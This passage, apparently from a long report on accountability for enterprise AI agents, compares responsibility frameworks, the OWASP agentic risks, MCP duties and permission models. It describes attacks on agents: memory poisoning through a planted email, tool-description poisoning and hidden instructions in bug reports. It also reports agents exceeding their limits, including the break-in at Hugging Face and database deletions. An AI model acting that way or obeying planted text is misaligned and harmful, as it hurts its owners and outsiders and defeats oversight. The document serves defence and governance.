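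The company can fix this by giving her that authority, but it can't give her control over a rented model or harness because it has none itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft whose review period ended in July, offers a partial answer. The control plane is all the controls an owner uses to monitor and direct its agents. These controls are spread across all ten layers rather than contained in a single product. When a supplier runs some of those layers, the owner has only the controls the supplier offers for them.

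The objection is a convincing reason not to blame individuals, since nobody should lose their job over an agent they could neither inspect nor switch off. It is less convincing as an excuse for the company, which can decide not to use an agent it can't control well enough.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

An owner also has little control if its agent takes orders from anyone who writes to it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the engine that AgenFleet uses, and had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and unrestricted command-line access on isolated virtual machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

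In this experiment, an agent's owner was the person who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look harmful, even when the requests didn't benefit the owner. Two agents, Mira and Doug, ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who didn't own them.

Another researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine unrelated emails.

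An agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the team had planted invented personal data. It refused to give a non-owner the social security number that appeared in one of the emails. When the non-owner asked for the whole email, Jarvis disclosed it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details.

The agents refused some requests. When a non-owner asked Doug, one of the agents, to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and declined, but revealed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

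Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to cause such failures to show that they can happen, not to measure how often they occur. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, so a company that gave its agent fewer tools would probably see less damage. Newer models may also refuse more often.

Under the alliance's rule, Ash's owner would answer for the 124 records. That is partly fair, because the owner gave the agent unrestricted access to the whole mailbox, but didn't train the model to give in to a stranger in a hurry. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility in the Jarvis case lies with whoever requested the emails or whoever created the agent without enough safeguards. The laptop buyer could face the same problem if the supplier's agent told the purchasing agent that the van was about to leave and asked for the full staff list.

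## Which threats the schemes cover and which they leave without an owner

Obeying strangers is only one of the ways agents can go wrong. OWASP, the non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) reports that dozens of security experts from industry, academia and government worked on it. None of the responsibility schemes follows this list, so comparing them against it is a fair way to find what they leave out.

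### The ten threats

1. *Agent goal hijack.* An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do. Prompt injection is the usual means.
2. *Tool misuse and exploitation.* The agent does harm with a tool it is supposed to have. The cause may be a vague instruction, manipulated text or more access than the task needs.
3. *Identity and privilege abuse.* The agent reuses, extends or leaks the credentials it inherited from a person or another program.
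4. *Supply chain vulnerabilities.* A tool, plugin or prompt from outside is already compromised when the company installs it.
5. *Unexpected code execution.* The agent writes or fetches code and runs it, so whoever influences the agent can influence what runs on the machine.
6. *Memory and context poisoning.* An attacker plants false information where the agent keeps notes or looks up documents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* notes that the effects can appear in later sessions or in other agents.
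7. *Insecure communication between agents.* An agent accepts a message without checking who sent it or whether someone altered it on the way.
8. *Cascading failures.* One agent's mistake reaches the agents that rely on it, and each of them adds to the damage.
9. *Exploitation of human trust.* A person approves a harmful action because the agent sounds sure of itself.
10. *Rogue agents.* An agent departs from its intended purpose and keeps working, while each of its actions may look normal.

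Supply chain attacks on agents have already happened. In August 2025, attackers hid malware in packages of Nx, a programming tool. The malware started AI coding tools already on developers' machines and used them to search for passwords and keys. It took about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims, according to IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen*.

A single incident can involve several of these threats. In *OWASP just released its first Top 10 for agentic AI*, the security vendor Straiker describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, which causes cascading failures that people miss because they trust the agent. The support-ticket case involves at least the first three threats, since planted text changed the agent's goal and the agent then misused its GitHub access with a developer's token.

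### How poisoned memory and cascading failures work

Suppose a purchasing agent reads a company's supplier mailbox. An email arrives with an ordinary question about a delivery and a line asking the agent to remember that finance has pre-approved invoices from a firm called Northgate. The agent answers the question and saves the line in its notes. Five weeks later, Northgate sends an invoice for $9,000, and the agent finds the note and pays without asking a clerk.

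The company had an approval rule, but the agent treated approval as already given. Microsoft (2026) describes the same weakness in its Digital Defense Report summary for security chiefs. Its red team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to test them, saw a policy stored in poisoned memory bypass approval prompts. Email was the most common way in. IT-Administrator reports that Microsoft's remedy is to have a fixed policy, rather than the model, trigger the approval request. The harness would then prompt the clerk about any payment to a new supplier, whatever the agent's notes contained.

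CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for limiting an agent's memory to the data its task needs, and the organisation accountable for rules on which kinds of information agents may keep between sessions. Both could have met these duties here, because the note was short, relevant and not confidential. CoSAI does not assign anyone to check whether a remembered statement is true. It does require data providers to track where their data comes from, but the attacker was the data provider in this case.

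A cascading failure can start with an ordinary error, without an attacker. Suppose a wholesaler's stock agent records a delivery of 400 boxes as 40. The purchasing agent detects a shortage and orders 360 more. The finance agent delays a payment to another supplier to cover the order, and the customer service agent tells shops to expect late deliveries. When a warehouse worker finds the other 360 boxes and corrects the stock figure, someone still has to cancel the order, pay the supplier and update the shops. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that systems have already collapsed because false information from one agent spread through whole workflows.

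Three of the four agents acted correctly on the number they received. The wholesaler owns all four, so it is clearly responsible to the shops. Within the company, though, each agent may have its own sponsor in a different department, and no sponsor has to check what passes between the agents. A simple control would be to have a person confirm any order far above the usual size. The purchasing department would have to pay for that check to catch errors made in the warehouse, so it may never introduce one.

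### The risk classes of the security agencies

Government agencies have grouped the dangers differently. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reports that the guidance focuses on critical infrastructure and defence, but most of it would apply to any large company.

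The agencies sort the risks into five classes, which Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026) explains briefly:

- *Privilege* risks come from agents with too many permissions.
- *Design and configuration* risks come from flaws in how someone built the agent or set it up.
- *Behaviour* risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended.
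- *Structural* risks arise when failures spread through a network of connected agents.
- *Accountability* risks come from logs that are hard to read and decisions that are hard to audit.

The first four classes roughly match entries on OWASP's list. For example, the wholesaler's case is a structural risk, and identity abuse is mostly a privilege risk. OWASP has no entry for accountability, but the agencies treat it as a separate danger. Shadow AI Watch explains in its summary that after an agent causes harm, investigators may struggle to tell whether the model, the configuration, the data or the operator was at fault. The agencies seem right to treat accountability separately, because a company that can't trace a failure can't fix it, and the agent may repeat it.

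The agencies arrange their advice by stage of work, which ExecutiveGov lists as designing agents, developing them, managing third-party components, deploying agents and operating them. The agencies tell organisations to introduce agents gradually, and A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that companies should start with lower-risk tasks. Sorting advice by stage helps a project manager more than it helps two companies in a dispute. If the Northgate note got through because the developer built the memory badly and the company never reviewed it, both are responsible, at different stages.

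### Coverage of each threat

A scheme may only *mention* a threat, or it may also name a *control* for the security team to install or an *owner* who is accountable if the threat isn't dealt with. The table shows the most that each publisher provides. Many entries take some interpretation, particularly for Microsoft, whose general matrix assigns responsibility for whole layers of an AI system instead of individual threats.

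| Threat | AWS matrix | CoSAI | Microsoft | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Control: filters on inputs and outputs | Owners: model provider for the model's weakness, developer for guardrails | Owner: customer | Owner: agent owner, while providers mark where text came from |
| Tool misuse | Control: limits on permitted actions | Owner: developer in one passage, harness maker in another | Owners: customer for enabling a connector, Microsoft for running Copilot's plugins | Owner: agent owner, while all five roles set limits |
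| Identity abuse | Control: identity checks, with a login for the agent from Scope 3 | Owner: organisation, but only for employees' access | Owner: customer | Owner: agent owner |
| Supply chain | No separate control | Owners: model provider for the model, developer for plugins | Owner: whoever runs the affected layer | Owner: agent owner |
| Code execution | Control: isolated environments | Control: sandbox from the harness maker, containers from the platform provider | Owner: whoever runs the affected layer | Owner: agent owner, while providers build the sandbox |
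| Memory poisoning | Control: protection of memory | Control: limits on what the agent keeps | Control: approvals triggered by fixed policy | Owner: agent owner |
| Communication between agents | Control: rules for how agents work together | Control: supplied by the harness maker, configured by the developer | Control: agents authenticate each other | Owner: each owner, for its own agent |
| Cascading failures | Control, in part: rules for how agents work together | None for the chain as a whole | Mention | Owner: each owner, for its own agent |
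| Human trust | Mention, outside the matrix | Owner: organisation, for training users | Owner: customer, for training users | Owner: agent owner |
| Rogue agents | Control: monitoring and automatic shut-off | Owner: depends on the autonomy level | Owner: customer, through the agent's sponsor | Owner: agent owner |

AWS offers at least a partial control for eight of the ten threats but doesn't name an owner for any of them. Its controls are useful to a company that already knows who does what. The Cloud Security Alliance names an owner for all ten, but only because it defines the agent owner as answerable for everything an agent does. That definition would also cover any new threat, and it doesn't help the security team identify who could have prevented the harm.

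Only the Cloud Security Alliance names an owner for poisoned memory, communication between agents and cascading failures. These problems start in an earlier session or in another agent, so the component that does the damage may be working properly. CoSAI and Microsoft assign responsibility by component or layer, which makes it hard for them to cover failures that build up between components. CoSAI mentions coordination between agents on platforms where customers build their own agents, but it marks the customer's part as "shared" without saying who makes the final decision.

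CoSAI largely leaves it to readers to assign each threat an owner. It suggests giving the framework to a language model as an instruction, and supplies a prompt for finding the owners of five risks: data poisoning, model evasion, model theft, prompt injection and supply chain compromise. The prompt covers who owns each risk, who builds the control, who verifies the control and who may accept the remaining risk. These questions are better than a single column for accountability, but two companies that run the prompt could easily get different owners for the same threat, which would leave ownership unsettled. Data poisoning could perhaps include poisoning of an agent's memory, but none of the five risks covers cascading failures.

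A company could combine the schemes by taking its controls from AWS, using CoSAI to decide which supplier repairs which component, and appointing an agent owner as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends. It would still have to write its own rules for what one agent may accept from another or from its own past sessions.

### What attackers actually try

Microsoft has some evidence of which threats are common. Four techniques made up roughly 90% of the attack activity it observed on AI systems running on its Azure cloud, Microsoft reports:

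| Technique | Share of observed attack activity |
|---|---|
| Malicious links | 52% |
| Jailbreaks | 16% |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% |
| Identity and credential abuse | 10% |

In malicious link attacks, an attacker gets a harmful address into text that a model or tool passes on. A person may click the link, or the software may open it automatically, and the address itself can carry confidential data to the attacker. IT-Administrator includes the resulting data theft in the same 52%. Responsibility falls mostly on the application's developer, who decides whether the software opens unchecked links. CoSAI lists filtering a system's outputs among the developer's duties. On paper, then, the developer is fairly clearly responsible for the most common attack in these figures.

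In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to break its rules. CoSAI cites a car dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a customer a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Most companies can discipline an employee who does this, but they have little power over a member of the public who tries it on a website.

The percentages measure attempts, so they don't show how often an attack worked or how much damage it did. An attacker can send thousands of malicious links with little effort, while a single stolen credential may be enough to empty a database. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft's testers found most of what they exploit in identity systems "has nothing to do with AI". They blame permanent access that is too broad and too loosely enforced. Identity accounts for only 10% of the activity, but that isn't a good reason for a company to make it the lowest priority.

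The figures also cover only one company's cloud and only what its tools recognised as an attack. Microsoft's summary gives shares without the number of attacks or customers behind them, and it doesn't separate agents from simpler AI applications. Microsoft says its full report covers July 2025 to June 2026 unless it states otherwise, a period when many companies were only starting to use agents. Poisoned memory may be under-represented because the attack can look like an ordinary email when it arrives. Attack figures also exclude mistakes that agents make without an attacker.

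Netskope, which sells software that monitors company data, counted differently, and attacks make up a tiny part of its results. Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double* reports its figures per 10,000 alerts about AI use. In 8,752, a person or agent had sent sensitive data to an AI application. In another 924, an AI service had returned information that the user or agent had no right to see. Prompt injection or jailbreaks accounted for 129.

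The two companies' figures are compatible, because Microsoft counted only attacks, while Netskope counted every policy breach its software detected. A Netskope alert may also be harmless, such as when an employee pastes in a document that looks more confidential than it is. Even so, unauthorised answers were about seven times as common as prompt injection and jailbreaks combined. Their weekly average per organisation rose from 12 to 31 over the past year. Netskope attributes the rise to companies connecting more data through MCP, and reports that MCP traffic grew by 375% in ten weeks. That explanation is plausible, but growth over ten weeks can't explain a whole year's increase.

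Judging by Netskope's numbers, the dull work of classifying data and deciding which of it the agent may return to whom matters a great deal. CoSAI and Microsoft both give most of that work to the customer.

### When the agent exceeds its task without an attacker

The schemes work best when an attacker gets past a control, because investigators can then look for the control that failed. They work less well when an agent simply does too much. Cycode cites a 2025 incident in which an agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

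On OWASP's list, this could count as tool misuse or a rogue agent. Neither fits perfectly, since the agent may only have been trying to finish its work. OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that renews a subscription is hard to classify for the same reason. In the agencies' terms, both cases are behaviour risks, because the agent pursued a goal in a way nobody intended.

Suppose a company uses a finished coding agent from a vendor, and the agent deletes the company's database during a freeze. The schemes give different answers about who is accountable:

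- Under Microsoft's approach, the customer chose what the agent could access, so much of the responsibility falls on the customer.
- Under CoSAI's autonomy rules, the application developer is accountable if the agent was working under supervision within set limits. For a finished product, that is the vendor.
- Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, the customer is the agent owner and answers for the deletion, whatever the vendor did.
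- AWS would recommend limits on the agent's actions and a person's decision before changes to valuable production data, without naming anyone who answers if these are missing.

What went wrong depends on what the freeze consisted of. If the company withdrew the agent's permission to change the database and the agent changed it anyway, a control failed and the vendor needs to explain why. If the freeze was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the permission still worked as designed, but the model did not follow the instruction. If an employee announced the freeze in a meeting and nobody told the agent, the agent had no instruction to follow.

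CoSAI partly anticipates this by asking that an agent's logs include attempts to cross its boundaries. But a log can only record violations of boundaries that someone has written down. For most agents, the permissions are the only written description of the task, and they are much broader than the task. An agent that is allowed to edit a database to fix one customer's address can usually edit other customers' addresses too.

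It seems fair to divide responsibility by what the parties had written down. The company should answer for limits it never set, and the vendor should answer to the company when its product ignores a limit it promised to respect. The hardest case is a limit stated in the agent's instructions. Vendors encourage customers to control agents in plain language, so a customer can reasonably expect "don't change anything this week" to have some effect. But every vendor warns that models make mistakes, and a large company should know better than to protect its production database with a sentence. None of the four schemes settles how much a customer may rely on an instruction.

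### When the injured party is an outsider

All of these schemes divide work among the companies that build, supply or use an agent. But an agent can also harm someone who has never dealt with any of those companies. The clearest examples from 2026 come from laboratory tests of AI models, not from agents deployed in enterprises.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack a real company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

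Responsibility on the agents' side was unusually simple because OpenAI had made the model and was running the test, so it was both the model provider in CoSAI's scheme and the agent owner in the Cloud Security Alliance's. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI still did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

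None of CoSAI's eight roles is for an outside person or company harmed by an agent, and Microsoft's matrix covers only Microsoft and the customer. When an enterprise's agent causes the harm, the evidence would probably be spread across several companies. The outsider has no contract with any of them, so they can't demand the logs or look up their rights in a shared responsibility matrix.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, the agent owner would be responsible for the damage, but an outsider still has to find out who the owner is. If an attack comes from rented servers, the outsider may see only the cloud provider's name.

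The schemes also have no role for a testing partner. After another set of tests in 2026, Meta blamed the configuration used by its partner Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. If that is accurate, it would help the two companies decide what to repair. Under the schemes, Irregular could count as the application developer if it assembled the agent and its environment, or as the deploying organisation if it put the agent to work. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, it isn't clear which of the two companies would be the agent owner.

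Neither case shows how often enterprise agents harm outsiders. Laboratories test the limits of what their models can do, often with fewer restrictions than a company would accept, while an agent that processes invoices usually has fewer tools and an easier task. But the relationships between the parties are much the same. Many companies pay a consultant to configure their agents. If the consultant leaves an agent with too much access and it damages another company's website, the deploying company can blame the configuration, as Meta did.

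As in the laptop case, the company that put the agent to work should deal with the damage first and then recover what it can from the consultant. If the agent was running a test, that company would normally be the one that commissioned the test, since it wanted the results and chose the partner. CoSAI could cover this by adding injured outsiders as a ninth role, with no duties, and making one party accountable for responding to them.

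## Who controls tool calls

An agent that damages an outsider's website or its own company's database does so through tool calls. Four checks can stop a call before it takes effect. The model can decline to request it, the harness can block it, the tool server can reject it, and the service that carries out the action can deny it. A different company usually runs each check, using different information.

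### Four checks on one call

The model provider is responsible for the first check, because it trains the model to ignore planted instructions. In the support-ticket case, the model had both the developer's request and the ticket, which is more information than GitHub had. But planted text can influence the model itself, so this check can fail when the company needs it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies by 1Password, which sells password and access management. Of the developers surveyed, 47% had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. Jason Meller of 1Password adds that in the company's own tests, models recognised phishing almost perfectly, but this didn't make an agent stop mid-task.

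The harness maker writes the second check, and users or administrators choose its settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that in this mode, a separate classifier model checks each call for destructive actions, such as deleting files in bulk, before it runs. The classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, so text planted in them can't trick it, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops and asks the developer. TecnoAndroid reports that a separate scan checks tool results before the main model reads them.

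In the ticket case, the classifier would probably have received the request to fix a bug and a command to install a new package. Without the ticket, it couldn't have detected that a stranger had suggested the package. Some bug fixes need a new package, so the classifier might well have allowed the call. An attempt to disable a security test would have been easier to catch.

Whoever operates the tool server is responsible for the third check. The server receives a call and a token but not the conversation that led to them, so the ticket server received only an ordinary request to read a ticket. If the agent then pushed its change with a normal upload command from the developer's machine, the push did not go through a tool server.

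GitHub runs the fourth check, using rules that its customer sets. Branch protection can require another developer to review a change before it joins the official code. But TecnoAndroid reports that administrators are exempt by default, and in a small team the developer may well be an administrator. The company could then have turned the rule on, believed that it covered everyone and still received the malicious change. Someone at the company has to extend the rule to administrators, preferably before connecting an agent to any administrator's account.

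*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security research, identifies the same split in defences. Traditional firewalls can't detect what a call is meant to achieve, and a model's safety filters can't detect what the call will do once it reaches another system. The harness comes closest to having both kinds of information, since it handles the request, the ticket and the push. Yet the companies that make harnesses accept little responsibility for what passes through them. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub have protections similar to Anthropic's but leave responsibility with the user, both on screen and in their terms. Atlassian, which makes a ticket system, treats using MCP clients with its products as the customer's own choice.

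### What the MCP specification requires

MCP is the obvious place to divide these duties because it already defines how harnesses and tool servers communicate. The 28 July 2026 version marks binding requirements with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD. The table combines Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) with the specification's authorization rules.

| Party | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
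| Tool server | Validate all inputs, control access, limit how often tools run, sanitise outputs, accept only tokens issued for that server | Notify subscribed clients when the list of tools changes, if the server supports this |
| Client (in the harness) | Name the server for which it wants a token, distrust a tool's annotations unless the server is trusted | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs, validate results before the model receives them, set time limits, keep logs |

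Annotations are a server's own descriptions of how its tools behave. The specification recommends but does not require the client duties that could have mattered most in the ticket case, so a harness can comply even if it passes a ticket straight to the model and never prompts the developer for input.

The ticket server has to sanitise its outputs, but it's unclear what that means for a support ticket. Software can strip out hidden characters or code, but it can't remove every instruction, because customers write requests like "please restore the old login page" and the company wants to read them.

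The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has stricter wording on consent, but that wording isn't binding. It says that hosts, the applications that contain the client, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". According to the same page, "must" is binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A message format can't make a harness display a dialog box, so a company has to ask its harness maker which of the recommendations the product follows, which "supports MCP" on a sales page doesn't make clear.

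NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) outlines gaps that need closing before organisations can use MCP confidently in security-critical environments. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the agency attributes much of the risk to how companies implement the protocol.

The July version of MCP leaves developers even more to implement. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Akamai believes developers of MCP servers and operators of platforms increasingly have to make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. For example, MCP no longer has sessions that tie one call to the next. A shop's server therefore gives the agent a basket number, which the agent sends back with each later call. The Model Context Protocol guidance advises the server to check every time that the caller may use that basket. Without this check,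 anyone who gets hold of the number may be able to change the order.

McLuckie (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, argues that the change also lets infrastructure teams govern MCP like their other systems, because each request carries its own identity information. This helps companies that have such teams, but a small firm that installs someone else's server depends on the server's developer to have implemented the checks correctly.

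### Tool poisoning

Each tool comes with a description, which the harness passes to the model as guidance on when to use the tool. In tool poisoning, the operator of a tool server, or someone who has broken into it, puts instructions for the model into that description. The employee who approved the tool may never read the description.

Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes a delayed attack. A tool works as advertised for days or weeks, then the server sends a changed description with instructions for the model to read a private file and attach its contents to an outgoing request. The harness loads the new description without asking for approval again, so the employee's original approval covers something they never agreed to.

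MCP's change notification offers little protection here, because the malicious server would have to send it. Even when an honest server sends one, it only prompts the harness to fetch the new list. The rule about distrusting annotations also doesn't stop the model from reading a description.

Nobody is consistently responsible for vetting third-party servers. MCP Servers' *MCP Security Best Practices* warns that the registries where developers find them are new and unevenly curated. It leaves vetting to the client's operator, who should pin the server's version, check its tool definitions for changes after each update, and read the descriptions before trusting them. But McLuckie recounts that developers often connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before the infrastructure team could ask any questions.

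Locking the version works for software the company installs itself. If someone else hosts the server, the operator can change a tool's description without releasing an update, so the company has to compare the text the server sends with an earlier copy. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that does this. The program also grades changes by severity and is meant to block calls when one of its checks malfunctions. According to Geordie's *MCP 2.0*, a new addition to MCP also gives the IT department central control over which servers employees may connect to. But Geordie, a vendor in this market, says most teams already struggle to keep their list of servers current.

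The deploying organisation should decide whether it trusts a server's operator, because it knows what data is at stake. The harness receives every tool description, so it could compare them over time and hold back a changed tool until someone approves it. It seems reasonable to expect harness makers to do this by default.

### The case for rules outside the agent

AWS wants companies to put the most important limits outside the agent altogether, in the "security box". Its argument has roughly four steps:

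1. A language model is probabilistic, and planted text can override the instructions its developer gave it.
2. A model therefore can't reliably enforce limits on itself.
3. A fixed rule in separate software gives the same answer to the same call, whatever the model has read.
4. So the limits on an agent belong in separate software.

Meller's observation about phishing supports the second step, since an agent that recognises an attack and carries on anyway provides poor protection. The third step is also correct, but it only guarantees that persuasion can't change the rule's decision, which may still be wrong.

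Suppose a company has an agent that clears out old files. Its deletion tool takes two parameters, a folder and a minimum age in days. An invented rule in simplified Cedar, the open-source rule language behind AWS's product, might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"cleanup",
  action == Action::"delete_files",
  resource
)
when {
  context.folder == "old-exports" &&
  context.min_age_days >= 90
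};
```

The agent may delete only files that are in the "old-exports" folder and at least 90 days old. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits.

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete old files from the payroll folder | Refused, wrong folder |
| Delete everything in "old-exports", including yesterday's files | Refused, too recent |
| Delete a 100-day-old export that the auditors still need | Allowed |
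| Move old payroll files into "old-exports", then delete them | Allowed, if another rule lets the agent move files |

The first two refusals are valuable, and no planted instruction can change them. The auditors' file is lost because the rule covers only age and location, while the reason to keep the file is in an email. The payroll files are lost because each call is acceptable on its own but the combination does harm. Better rules would also restrict moving files, but somebody has to think of that first. The storage service could also refuse to delete any file the company has placed on hold, whichever tool sends the request.

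AWS wants a human to decide on changes to high-value production data, and doesn't claim that fixed rules are enough. It also expects that specialised AI agents might one day replace some of those rules. This is hard to reconcile with the second step of its argument, because if a model can't be trusted to enforce limits, a second model has much the same weakness. One answer is to give the second model less text to work from. Claude Code's classifier is not deterministic, but text planted in a tool result can't reach it directly. Keeping untrusted text away from the system that enforces limits may matter about as much as making that system predictable.

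### Two agent products under attack

Fixed rules also have to cover every way of doing a forbidden thing, which is difficult when a tool has many uses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025 to find out whether strict coding standards and formal reviews had made them safer than open-source ones.

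The first product helped developers resolve bug reports on GitHub. When a repository's owner added a special tag to a report, one or more agents looked for the faulty code and suggested repairs, and a judging module chose among them. The owner could also have other agents write the change for a developer to review. Access to the product's code sped up the testers' work, but they think a determined outsider could have learned much the same by experimenting.

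The testers first acted as someone who could open bug reports but not change any code. When a report contained an invented error message that didn't match the code, the agents often treated the report as correct, so an attacker could steer the proposed repair. The testers could also hide instructions in parts of a report that GitHub doesn't display, so the owner who added the tag would see an ordinary bug report while the agents received the full text. The agents' detailed replies made it easier to refine a failed attack, and anyone could practise on their own repository.

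The product had a fixed rule outside the model. Its command-line tool accepted only commands on an approved list and rejected certain dangerous options. The testers got around this by using lesser-known features of some approved commands to start other programs. They reached the system that hosted the agents and, from there, cloud storage that held copies of other repositories.

AWS could correctly reply that its security box is supposed to be comprehensive and that a list of command names isn't. The argument holds best for tools like one that issues refunds, where a company can write a complete rule covering the amount and the recipient. A company can't anticipate everything someone might do with a command line, so it also needs to isolate the agent in an environment where even a successful attack can't reach anything important.

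The second product let users build and publish their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would connect the host system to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. This directly supports AWS's claim that models can't police themselves. A debugging screen also let users run code without involving the model, so safety training could not have prevented it. The platform had few restrictions because it was meant for development, and its makers assumed that users would add safeguards before deploying an agent.

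Two products can't show how common these weaknesses are, and newer models may resist more of the attacks. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026. They found many more defences, including isolated environments for tools, but the main session ran outside isolation by default. The permission rules were so complex that users could easily set them up wrongly. The researchers conclude that developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to end users who can't fully assess the risks. They want researchers to supply ready-made isolated environments that developers can add with a simple call. This seems more realistic than expecting every company that builds an agent to know what each command can do.

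### Approval by a person

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary. The team behind the GitHub assistant told the testers that anyone who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner couldn't see the hidden text, and agreeing to a repair doesn't mean agreeing to whatever a stranger has written.

Approval can also fail when users can see everything, because they stop reading. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. By August, the company put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

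In a controlled test, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command disguised as a routine prompt partway through a coding session. Hyrax reports that only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Paid testers may care less about a test project than developers do about their own code, and Anthropic was comparing people with a feature it wanted customers to use. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large, and the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, so it doesn't replace limits on what the agent can access.

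In August 2026, Anthropic replaced permission prompts with auto mode as the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Customers on Claude Enterprise, the API and Amazon Bedrock still have to turn auto mode on. Judging by the test, the new default probably makes smaller customers safer. It also makes Anthropic more responsible for the result, because a firm that never changed the settings didn't choose the classifier or its error rate.

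Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, quoted by Mondaq, calls overreliance on human approval "a systemic risk", because an attacker can often manipulate the system that decides whether to ask a human. This risk doesn't depend on users getting tired, since even an attentive clerk can't reject a payment that the agent never submits for approval, as in the case of the false note about Northgate. Microsoft recommends using a fixed policy to trigger approvals, which avoids the problem because the policy is a rule outside the agent, of the kind AWS wants.

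That still leaves harm that builds up over many steps. Kida Chung-Ta Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise a task and harnesses request approval for single operations, but the damage lies in the outcome. A user can approve dozens of reasonable commands without being asked about their combined effect. Huang cites an Amazon coding tool that decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, leading to a 13-hour outage at AWS. The engineers had authorised help with coding, but nobody had authorised that decision.

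Asking people to approve a whole plan may work better. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through single prompts by reflex. Some of those rejections are surely about taste or technical approach rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans they reject. A plan can't cover instructions the agent encounters later, so the harness should ask for approval again when the work departs from the plan.

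The harness maker designs the approval prompt, the company decides which actions need one, and the employee approves or rejects each of those actions. In the ticket case, a prompt that asked only whether to push the change would have given the developer almost no information. The harness had handled both the ticket and the push, so it could have displayed the new package and warned that the agent had just read text from outside the company. A developer who approves the change after such a warning should answer for that decision, but if the prompt left out the warning, most of the fault lies with the harness maker.

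## Whose permissions the agent uses

Even when a developer approves a push, the agent can change only what its credentials allow. In the support-ticket case, a credential limited to one repository would have protected the other repositories, even if the model, the harness and the developer had all missed the attack.

### Four ways to let an agent in

Suppose an accountant in a company's Leeds office asks an agent why the office went over budget in June. The answer is in the company's finance database. The accountant is allowed to read the Leeds accounts, but not the York accounts or the payroll.

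The company could let the agent log in as the accountant, with her password or token. It could give the agent a shared service account, a login that several programs use. It could also give the agent its own identity, either alone or along with proof that the agent is working for the accountant.

| The agent's authority | What it can reach | What the database log shows | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
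| The accountant's credentials | Everything she can, including any invoices she may approve | The accountant | She or the identity team, but changing her password or suspending her account disrupts her work too |
| A shared service account | Whatever any of the programs needs, here all the accounts and the payroll | The account, but no program or person | Its administrator, who also stops the other programs |
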